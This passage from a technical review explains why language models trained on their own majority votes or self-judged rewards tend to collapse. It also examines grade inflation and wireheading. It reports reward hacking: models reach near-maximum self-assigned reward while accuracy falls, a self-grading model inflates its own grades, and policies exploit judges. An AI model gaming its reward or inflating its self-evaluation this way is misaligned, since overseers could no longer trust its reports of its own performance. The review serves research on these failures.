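At p = 0.6, attempts that give A earn the reward 84% of the time and attempts that give B earn it 64% of the time. F is 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.048, so training pushes p up. At p = 0.4, F is −0.048, so training pushes p down. F is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at about p = 0.79, and falls towards zero as p approaches 1. GRPO multiplies F by √2 at every p.

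An individual update can still reinforce the less likely answer. Under GRPO, three attempts that all agree produce no update. At p = 0.6, answer B wins the vote in 40% of the groups that do produce one. A problem that starts near an even split can therefore settle on either answer by chance.

With more attempts, the result of the vote depends less on chance. At p = 0.6, A wins the vote 65% of the time with three attempts and about 95% of the time with 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 16, 32 and 64 attempts for a small mathematics model and finds that accuracy is steadier during training with more attempts. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to select it.

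### How sharpening can raise accuracy

Sharpening can improve a model's accuracy without correcting any problem where its most common answer is wrong. Suppose that on six problems out of ten, the right answer is the most common and appears in 50% of attempts. On the other four, the right answer appears in 20% of attempts and one wrong answer in 40%. Average accuracy is 38%. If the model sharpens until it always gives its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 60%, even though the model no longer gives the right answer to four of them. The limit of sharpening is the accuracy that majority voting would have given before training.

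In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on majority votes for 200 steps, using 128 mathematics problems selected so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, just under the 50% that full sharpening would give. Even with 32 attempts per problem, the trained model found the right answer to only 56.1% of the problems.

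He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general-purpose language model, on 25 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's default answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely token, changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. On the two problems that improved, the highest-scoring attempt during training was usually correct, even though the default answer started out wrong.

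### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how long such gains last. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. At each step the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each, and a policy-gradient method reinforced the attempts that gave the majority answer, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. They ran the same training with true answers for comparison. The training problems came from three sets:

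- 12,000 problems from MATH;
- 919 problems from past years of AIME, an American mathematics competition;
- 17,398 problems from DAPO, a harder collection taken mostly from a competition-training website.

The accuracy figures come from competition problems outside the training sets. On the MATH and AIME sets, the self-scored model matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on true answers. On all three sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's.

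On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell steeply. The peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained with true answers, which kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. A model trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data showed the same pattern. A self-scoring loop has "collapsed" when its internal score is near its maximum but its true performance is far below its peak.

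The collapsed model's outputs contained a stretch of nearly random text followed by the same template answer, almost regardless of the problem. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers are perfectly consistent and it earns the maximum reward, as does a model that solves every problem correctly every time. The reward doesn't distinguish between these behaviors, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn.

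*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base drifted towards answering "1" to every problem under majority-vote training. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

This is both a loss of skill and objective drift in the scorer, but it isn't evidence of a new goal. On a problem whose true answer is 7, the answer 7 would once have won the vote, but now 1 would win.

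### Each score fails in its own way

He et al. compared five scores on the DAPO problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. Their default set-up used eight attempts per problem, GRPO and no KL penalty. With these defaults, the majority-vote run initially matched or beat training on true answers in accuracy on three competition benchmarks, but its accuracy then declined while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

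Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and with tuned settings neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so the model can't raise its score by changing the wording of its solution. This also helps explain why the template answers could follow random text, which doesn't lower the score under a vote but would score badly on entropy.

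Using sequence probability as the reward made solutions too short. A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are each below 1, so every extra token lowers the reward. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution scores 0.35 and a 100-token solution scores less than 0.00003.

Rewarding negative entropy or average log-probability led to repetition instead. These scores average over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable tokens. The same 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.105. Adding 300 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, raises the average to −0.027 without improving the answer. The loop then rewards repetition, which nobody intended.

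In majority-vote training, the starting model strongly affected how soon the internal reward stopped matching the true one. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy, which is how often the two matched, dropped to nearly zero by step 200. A model of the same size that had already learned from worked solutions stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from a different family, failed by step 40.

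From this, He and colleagues developed a test called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, so briefly training candidates until they collapse could help researchers choose a model worth training. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers. The paper lists the test as needing no answer key, but its definition of reward accuracy requires one, so a fully closed loop couldn't use the test in that form.

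### A collapse with real rewards

Accuracy can rise and then collapse without self-scoring, so this pattern alone doesn't show that self-scoring is at fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used REINFORCE to train Qwen-2.5-7B to write code, and a program ran the code to decide each reward. In one 200-step run, the share of attempts that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero. Wrong pseudo-labels cannot explain the drop, because the model didn't score itself. Lin attributes the fall to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns that had earned reward.

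A KL penalty didn't prevent this. Lin ran three 50-step training periods, each starting from the model the previous one produced, both with and without the penalty. All of them peaked at 94% or higher. With a penalty of 0.05 they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and without one they ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. The penalty may have kept later periods close to a model that was already damaged. The long run used a single random seed, but the pattern recurred in chains of shorter periods with several seeds, where the 7B model lost an average of about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of each period under both REINFORCE and GRPO.

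Self-scoring looks more clearly like the cause of the failure in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, because the model trained on true answers to the same problems kept improving. Rewards from a program fall when performance does, so anyone watching them can see that something is wrong, but rewards from a majority vote rise as the model gets worse.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues conclude that it is, for any reward drawn from the model's own signals. Across the five scores, they varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Several results complicate this conclusion.

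The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test set. Labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174 of them, were enough to find a stopping point close to the best for all the test sets. Stopping there protects the gains, but it depends on labels from outside the agent. The agent can't find the peak from its own reward, which rises both before and after it. A sudden jump in reward and KL divergence might warn of the decline without labels, although in this experiment the jump came when accuracy was already falling.

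Another option is to keep the pseudo-labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answers and trained against them. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that updating the labels contributes to collapse. In one test, He and colleagues also fixed their rewards, which they took from eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, and made 1,024 updates without generating new attempts. The reward reached its maximum and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. The model was learning from attempts written by an earlier version that it resembled less and less, so the old attempts may have contributed more to the collapse than the fixed labels did. Still, the result shows that fixing the labels isn't enough on its own to prevent collapse.

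Choosing easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most, a selection that requires no true answers. Training stayed stable for three passes through the data and reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. By the logic of sharpening, this works as long as the majority answer is usually correct when agreement is high, as it was for this model on these problems.

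Many researchers use these scores only for test-time training, in which the model trains on the unlabelled problems it has to solve. These problem sets are often small, and training on small sets was stable in tests by He and colleagues. Their model improved without collapsing when it trained on 40 competition problems. Shafayat and colleagues had a similar result with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Their model soon gave the same answer to each problem almost every time, which left almost nothing for further updates to reinforce.

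Training on a small set of problems is still unsafe if most majority answers are wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, where its pseudo-labels were almost never correct. Agreement among its sampled answers approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Sharpening alone would be enough to produce this result.

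However, wrong majorities don't always do harm. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of its attempts. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems one at a time. The highest-scoring attempts at these problems were mostly wrong, but the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

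Part of the gain may come from habits that don't depend on the answer, such as writing it in the expected format. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches of problems instead of single ones, by examining whether the errors in the votes share a common component. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions should partly cancel when training averages over a batch, while errors that all push it towards answering "1" add up. According to the same paper, it is unsettled when training without labels works.

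To try to stop one answer from taking over, Hwang and Hwang rewarded rare answers. An answer given by n of G attempts earns a bonus of −c · log(n/G), and the majority answer also earns a reward of 1. If seven of eight attempts agree, the odd one out earns c · log 8, and each of the others earns c · log(8/7) + 1. The rare answer earns more when c · log 7 is greater than 1, or c is above about 0.514. In their language-model runs, the change came at a c between 0.45 and 0.6, consistent with this threshold. With c at 0.6, a single answer took at least 95% of the attempts on no more than 2% of the problems they counted, compared with 66% to 79% without the bonus.

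The bonus kept correct answers among the model's attempts but didn't favor them over wrong ones. With 32 attempts per problem, the model found the right answer at least once on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without the bonus, but its single-attempt accuracy fell from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, both below the untrained model's 60.3%. In their mathematical model of a single problem, Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it cannot correct a wrong majority.

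A strong KL penalty has the same limitation. At β = 0.5, it would hold the wrong answer from the earlier example at 83%, so that answer would still be the most likely one. Penalties used in practice are usually far weaker. Hwang and Hwang estimate that a coefficient of 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, is much too small to keep one answer from taking over.

The sharpening theorem therefore predicts only that a model will become nearly certain of its first majority answer on each problem, not that it will inevitably collapse. If nothing else happened, accuracy would end at the level that majority voting gave before training. A model that had reached 44.0% should not then fall to 2.4% by answering "1" to everything. The winning answer must have changed on many problems, which contradicts the theorem's first assumption. Ding makes a related criticism of the single-problem theory,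 which explains why each problem settles on its own majority answer but not why all of them would move to the same one.

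## Why training on many tasks can collapse to a single answer

The number of training problems may help explain why every problem can move to the same answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes using random subsets of the DAPO problems, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the model showed reward hacking: it earned more and more majority-vote reward while its votes matched the true answers less often. When the 32-problem and 512-problem runs were each repeated with three random seeds, all three 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

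Sharpening theory doesn't predict this, because it treats one problem at a time. Longer training can't explain the difference either, because every run had 600 steps of 32 problems. The model collapsed when it trained on 16,384 problems and saw each one at most twice. It saw each problem about 38 times in the run with 512 and 600 times in the run with 32.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems lets the model memorise individual answers through local changes, while training on a large set changes its whole policy. In support, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. But a collapse would also increase the divergence, so this doesn't establish what caused the collapse. Ding proposes a more specific mechanism, in which problems influence each other through the parameters they share.

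### One part that every problem shares

Each of the N problems in Ding's model has two possible answers, + and −. The logit of problem i, which is the logarithm of the odds that the solver answers +, is

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ sets the strength of that shared effect. In a language model, v could stand for a tendency to use a certain answer format, give short answers or output a particular number.

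On average, a training attempt pushes a problem's logit by F(z), the sharpening update derived earlier. F is positive when + is ahead and negative when − is ahead. Training samples problems at random, so u_i changes only when problem i comes up, but v changes whenever any problem does. With a learning rate of η, the average change per step is

change in z_i = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all N problems. The λ appears squared because it scales both how much each problem moves v and how much v then moves each problem.

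Only the first term shrinks as the training set grows. With λ = 0.1 and 100 problems, both terms have a weight of 0.01, leaving out η. With 10,000 problems, the first weight falls to 0.0001 while the second stays at 0.01, so a problem's own votes count for little if the other problems push in a common direction.

If half the problems lean towards + and the other half lean equally strongly towards −, their effects on v cancel. Collapse can occur only if something upsets this balance and the imbalance then grows.

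### Why a small imbalance can grow

Suppose half the logits are at 0.5 and half at −0.5, so the solver gives its preferred answer to each problem 62% of the time. Random sampling then raises every logit by 0.1. The problems at 0.6 now have F = 0.067 and those at −0.4 have F = −0.047. The average is about 0.010, so v moves further towards +. The shift has strengthened the push from the positive half by making the solver more decided on those problems, and weakened the push from the negative half by making it less decided there.

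The result reverses when the solver is confident. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same shift moves them to 2.1 and −1.9. F is then 0.076 for the first half and −0.084 for the second, so the average is −0.004 and v moves back. When the solver is nearly certain, its attempts at a problem rarely disagree, so becoming more certain weakens that problem's push.

The change happens at the peak of F, where |z| = ln(2 + √3), or about 1.317, and the preferred answer has a probability of 79%. If every logit has size a, a small common shift w grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a), where F′ is the slope of F. The slope is positive below 1.317 and negative above it, so the shift grows when a is below 1.317 and shrinks when a is above it.

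### The critical number of problems

While the shift grows, each problem also sharpens. Its logit moves away from zero at the rate (η/N) · F(a), and once it passes 1.317 the shift starts to shrink. Adding problems slows this sharpening and so gives the shift more time. Dividing the growth rate of the shift by the rate of sharpening removes the learning rate:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a)

Integrating from the starting value of a up to 1.317 gives the total growth in the logarithm of w:

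Λ = λ²N · ln[F*/F(a)]

F* is the peak value of F, about 0.096. If the shift starts at a small size δ, it reaches δ · e^Λ. The problems that leaned the other way flip when this is roughly 1, which gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

For a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576 and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.61. The critical number is therefore about 900 at λ = 0.1 and about 225 at λ = 0.2.

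Ding tested the formula in simulations with random batches and real votes among three attempts. The majority answer started out correct on 80% of the problems. At a = 0.5, half the runs had collapsed by 536 problems for λ = 0.1 and by about 100 for λ = 0.2. The formula's predictions with δ = 0.01 were about twice as high. Part of the gap comes from the rough condition for flipping, since solving the equations exactly, without noise, lowers the prediction of 900 to about 700. Ding also estimates that the sampling noise corresponded to a δ closer to 0.02.

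Above the threshold, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level. At 584 problems, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, and the outcome was decided within about 100 passes through the data.

The formula was better at predicting how the threshold would change. These are the thresholds from the simulations:

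| What changed | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| Shared strength λ, from 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 → 60 |
| Starting logit a, from 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 → 8,740 |
| Batch size, from 8 to 128 | 355 → 765 |
| Attempts per problem under GRPO, from 3 to 16 | 548 → 1,557 |
| Plain gradient descent to Adam, at λ = 0.2 | about 100 → 899 |

Language-model training commonly uses Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, or a close variant. The threshold is higher with Adam, which is one reason not to treat 900 and 225 as estimates for real systems.

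When every problem started with a logit size above 1.317, no answer flipped in any run, even with 16,384 problems. But when 30% of the logits started at a size of 0.3 and the rest at 2, runs began to collapse at around 14,700 problems, even though most of the set was confident.

### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to read six digits and decide whether the first three add up to more than the last three. After brief training on true labels, different versions of the model were 82% to 92% accurate. From that point, they learned only from majority votes among three attempts.

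One design ran the network twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted the second output from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that raises the output equally on all inputs, which removes the shared direction. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, on training sets of up to 2,048 problems. Ding then added a single parameter that moves every output together. When the parameter's effect was at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own output, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

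A network that must reverse its answer when the halves of its input swap cannot give the same answer to every input, so the stable runs are less surprising than they look. Restoring the shared direction is a better test because it left the network's other couplings almost unchanged, and the collapse came back. In an ordinary version of the network, none of the six runs collapsed when trained on 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

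Predictions of which networks would collapse were less successful. Before the self-scored training, Ding measured how an update on one problem changed the network's outputs on others. Some of this coupling is protective, because learning one problem can make the network more confident in its different answers to other problems. In the simulations, enough protective coupling prevented collapse for every number of problems tested, up to 32,768.

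For 71% of the combinations of network settings and training-set size, a simulation using these measurements correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse. Always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73%. The measurements ranked riskier runs above safer ones fairly well but underestimated the risk of collapse. In 43 combinations, the simulation predicted stability but most runs collapsed, while in only one it predicted collapse but most runs stayed stable.

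In one confident network, 17 of 42 runs collapsed, although the simple model predicted that almost none would. Confident problems are safe in the simple model, then, but not reliably safe in a trained network. Couplings can change during training, and in one case most of the protective coupling disappeared in the first pass through the data. But the couplings changed little in the confident network, so its collapses remain unexplained.

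### Balanced answers can still be wrong

One remedy, which Ding calls a marginal-entropy bonus, is to reward the solver for using both answers equally often across a batch. The bonus has no effect when the answers are already balanced, so the solver can still become more confident in its answer to each problem. The theory predicts that any weight above 0.5 will stop a shift toward the same answer on all problems, and in the simple model such a bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy.

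In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus and none of 24 did at weights of 0.5 or more, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network has other shared directions, which push some problems towards + and others towards −, and one of these could grow once the bonus suppressed the uniform shift. The network ended up giving confident answers, balanced between + and −, that followed its own rule. That rule matched no simple feature of the input more than 58% of the time.

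A monitor that checks only for repeated answers would miss this failure. The scorer has drifted, as it did for the model that answered "1" to everything, but in neither case is the drift evidence of a new goal.

### Evidence from language models

Ding's paper is a single-author preprint and tests no large language model, but other work supports parts of the mechanism. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026) trained models on majority votes over 1,024 problems. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but was converging on a single output after 500 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen far more mathematics before this training, improved when trained on the same number of problems.

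The size of the training set therefore doesn't determine by itself whether training collapses. Shafayat and colleagues also had stable training on about 5,800 problems, the third of DAPO where their model's answers agreed most. That fits Ding's prediction that confidence raises the threshold, although neither experiment measured the shared coupling.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* attributes less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem to that problem's own part of the update, at batch sizes of 64 to 128. Nearly all of the change came from the other problems in the batch. Their influence was often helpful. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still favoured correct answers on 82% of them.

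The errors in the votes had almost no common direction, so they largely cancelled out. To test the effect of a shared direction, the researchers gave 20% of the responses the wrong reward, either at random or by a rule based on response length. Random errors left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Length-based errors lowered the cosine between the update and the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

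Drift can therefore spread through shared parameters, but this causes harm only if the errors on different problems push in the same direction. The measurements cover only the first 20 training steps, long before the collapses that He et al. and Shafayat et al. observed. Over steps 3 to 11, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

The effect of training set size may also depend on the scorer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge model supplies the reward, and cutting the training set to 20% made the trained model learn to exploit the judge sooner.

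### When the agent keeps adding tasks

Ding's problem set is fixed, so applying the model to an agent that writes new tasks is an extrapolation. In the model, a shift common to all the tasks grows when the average of F′ over them is positive. F′ is 0.114 for an undecided task with a logit of 0.3 and −0.039 for a confident task with a logit of 2. About three confident tasks therefore offset one undecided task, and the shift grows if more than roughly a quarter of the tasks are undecided.

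With a fixed set of tasks, the agent eventually becomes confident on all of them and the danger of collapse passes. An agent that keeps adding tasks it can't yet answer consistently could stay in the dangerous range indefinitely. Some task generators target this range. According to He and colleagues, R-Zero rewards its generator for tasks on which the solver is about 50% confident. With two possible answers, 50% confidence is a logit of zero, where a common shift grows fastest. Discarding old tasks would increase the danger, because the tasks the agent already answers confidently hold the shift back.

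Ding suggests starting with problems on which the model is already confident, or training in small chunks, but hasn't tested either. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends almost the opposite, a steady supply of fresh and varied problems, so that errors don't build up on the same problems. The two recommendations conflict less if the new tasks lead to unrelated mistakes. An agent that writes its own tasks may struggle to ensure this, since the same parameters produce both the tasks and the answers. Even tasks on different subjects can lead to the same mistake.

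## Judges that are retrained on their own verdicts

A language model that writes its own tasks and answers can also grade the answers. When prompted to review an answer, it writes a verdict with a score, which is used as the training reward. The same parameters produce the answers and the verdicts, so every update to the model also changes the judge.

Retraining a judge on its own verdicts can change how it ranks two answers, even if the model still writes each of them as often as before. A majority vote cannot shift in this way, because its ranking changes only when the model's own answers do. Suppose the judge scores a short answer 4.2 out of 5 and a long one 4.0. If training on other prompts moves those scores to 4.3 and 4.6, the next update will favour the long answer, whereas a frozen judge would still have ranked the short one higher.

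### The self-rewarding procedure

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) described the version of this loop that later ones build on. They argued for retraining the judge because a frozen one cannot improve along with the model it trains, so its quality eventually limits training. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example verdicts, keeping only verdicts whose scores agreed with human rankings.

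1. A language model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, three times, and the scores are averages of the three.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair, unless their scores tie.
5. Training on the pairs produces a new model, which writes and grades the next round's answers.

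The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the winning answer, l is the losing one, π₀ is a reference model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Minimising the loss raises the probability of w relative to l. The loss uses which answer won but not the gap between the scores, so a pair scored 5 and 4 counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 1.

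After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares the answers. The judge's verdicts also moved slightly closer to human ones. When humans had ranked one answer above another, it agreed with them 78.7% of the time before the two rounds and 81.7% after them, although the rounds added no new example verdicts.

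Over the same two rounds, the average answer more than doubled in length, and accuracy fell by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points on four of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may explain part of the higher win rate. Their loop also relied on outside models. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts, and the researchers decided when to stop by having Claude 2, another company's model, compare answers during training. They call the results preliminary and expect the gains to level off.

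### Later versions and the number of rounds

Yuan and colleagues trained the judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains it directly by adding a meta-judge, which compares two verdicts on the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The preferred and rejected verdicts also become training pairs. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers, judges and meta-judges. To discourage long answers, a fixed rule picks the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring answer as the loser.

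Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, studied why the gains shrink. Using GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge, they found that the quality difference between the model's best answers (the winners) and its worst (the losers) shrank ninefold over the rounds of self-rewarding training. They prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the DPO update vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. Training then stalls, whether or not the loop's standard has drifted. Their main remedy is to use the initial model's worst answer as the loser whenever it scores below all the current model's answers.

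These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

| Source | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Self-rewarding | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Self-rewarding with the length rule | 25.1 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Meta-rewarding | 25.1 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
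| Wang and colleagues | Self-rewarding | 6.0 | 11.0 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Self-rewarding with losers from the initial model | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 29.1 |

The starting models differ, so only rows from the same paper are comparable. Improvement from plain self-rewarding slows by the third or fourth round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, both four-round self-rewarding runs scored slightly lower in the fourth round than in the third, though the drops are within the margin of error. Four rounds is a short test for an agent that might train on itself indefinitely. All these win rates are based on another language model's judgments.

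An outside judge doesn't always do better than self-judging. Wang and colleagues got better results when they replaced self-judging with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, but a 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the model judging itself. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a 34-billion-parameter outside reward model did worse than self-judging in the first round, perhaps because it favoured long answers.

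*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing versions of the method perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds, but they don't apply to written verdicts because its reward is a confidence score, the log-probability of the answer.

### When self-judging can help

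Self-judging brings in no facts from outside the model, so it can improve the answers only by making use of something the model can already recognise but doesn't reliably produce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average accuracy of model f, and J(f[w]) is its accuracy after the judge's scores reweight its answers. If the judge simply accepts or rejects each answer, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

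gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly (p = 0.4), and its judge accepts 80% of the right answers (a = 0.8) and 30% of the wrong ones (b = 0.3). The accepted answers are then 64% accurate, 24 percentage points above the model's overall accuracy. If a equals b, this gap is zero, and training on the accepted answers teaches the model nothing about which are right. If b is larger than a, training makes the model worse. The judge must therefore accept the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones, which is a more exact version of what researchers often say, that a model must judge better than it generates.

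Training uses up this advantage. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% contain errors that its judge catches, and 20% contain errors that its judge misses. If the model learns to produce only what the judge accepts, 67% of its answers will be right and 33% will contain the missed errors. The judge now accepts every answer, so another round of training adds nothing. The average verdict is perfect, but the reward-accuracy gap is 0.33.

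Song and colleagues found much the same pattern on school mathematics problems. For models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every size. The chance that at least one of a model's many attempts at a problem was right also fell over the rounds. They suggest that the model converged on wrong answers because the judge couldn't recognise rare correct ones.

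The gap also depends on the model and the task. In mathematics, nearly none of the judging methods gave the smallest models a positive gap. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 percentage point even for a model that answered 41% correctly, presumably because checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and the solutions it accepted were correct 17 percentage points more often.

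A policy can also exploit the errors of a separate judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and a stronger judge accepted the wrong answer. Training on true answers raised that model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while training on the judge's verdicts left it roughly unchanged.

Better judging can make a large difference, though. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies earned nearly the maximum reward from separate judges, whether or not those judges reasoned before scoring. Re-evaluating the answers with a larger model revealed severe reward hacking in the policies trained with judges that didn't reason, but real improvement in those trained with judges that did.

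### When raising the grade beats doing the task

In the self-rewarding loop, training changes the answers directly and the verdicts only indirectly. If training also reinforces the grade itself, the model can earn more by simply writing a higher number. Manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task is called wireheading. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which it is the best policy:

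- rewards lie between 0 and 1;
- in every state, the agent can take a manipulating action that earns 1, whatever the quality of its work;
- no action that does the task earns more than r on average, where r is below 1.

With discount factor γ, an agent that always manipulates earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. An agent that does the task honestly once, for an average reward of r, and then acts optimally earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating at that step therefore earns at least 1 − r more, for any value of γ. If r is 0.7, the difference is at least 0.3.

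The proof covers what the best policy is, and training may not find it. To test that, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Honest | Yes | True score, ignoring the grade |
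| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, the true score was about 0.20. The gap between reward and accuracy, which Africa and Ting call grade inflation, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

Part of the 0.55 may come from comparing two different scales. The true score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score well below 1. The extra 0.37 is better evidence because the two conditions used the same grading prompt and differed only in whether the grade set the reward.

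Inflation was much smaller where the answers were clearly right or wrong, at about 0.20 for film reviews. In arithmetic, Mistral learned to inflate its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75. The experiment used two fairly small models and a very simple way to cheat, and larger models might behave differently.

### Inflated grades and a changed standard

A judge can give higher grades without changing which answers it prefers. If it starts giving 4 and 5 to two answers that used to get 3 and 4, the same answer wins, and DPO trains on the same pair. Grade inflation starts to matter at the top of the scale, where both answers can get 5 and the tied pair drops out of training. For objective drift, the relevant change is in how the judge ranks the answers, which can happen even if the average grade stays the same.

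*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides clear evidence of inflation in a retrained judge. The researchers had successive judges score answers written by the original model, so better answers couldn't explain higher scores. The average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training the judge. The meta-judge, whose choices between verdicts were used to train the judge, increasingly rewarded high scores. When two verdicts gave different scores, it picked the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two of the four rounds, and report that the meta-judge's growing bias towards whichever verdict came first held back further improvement.

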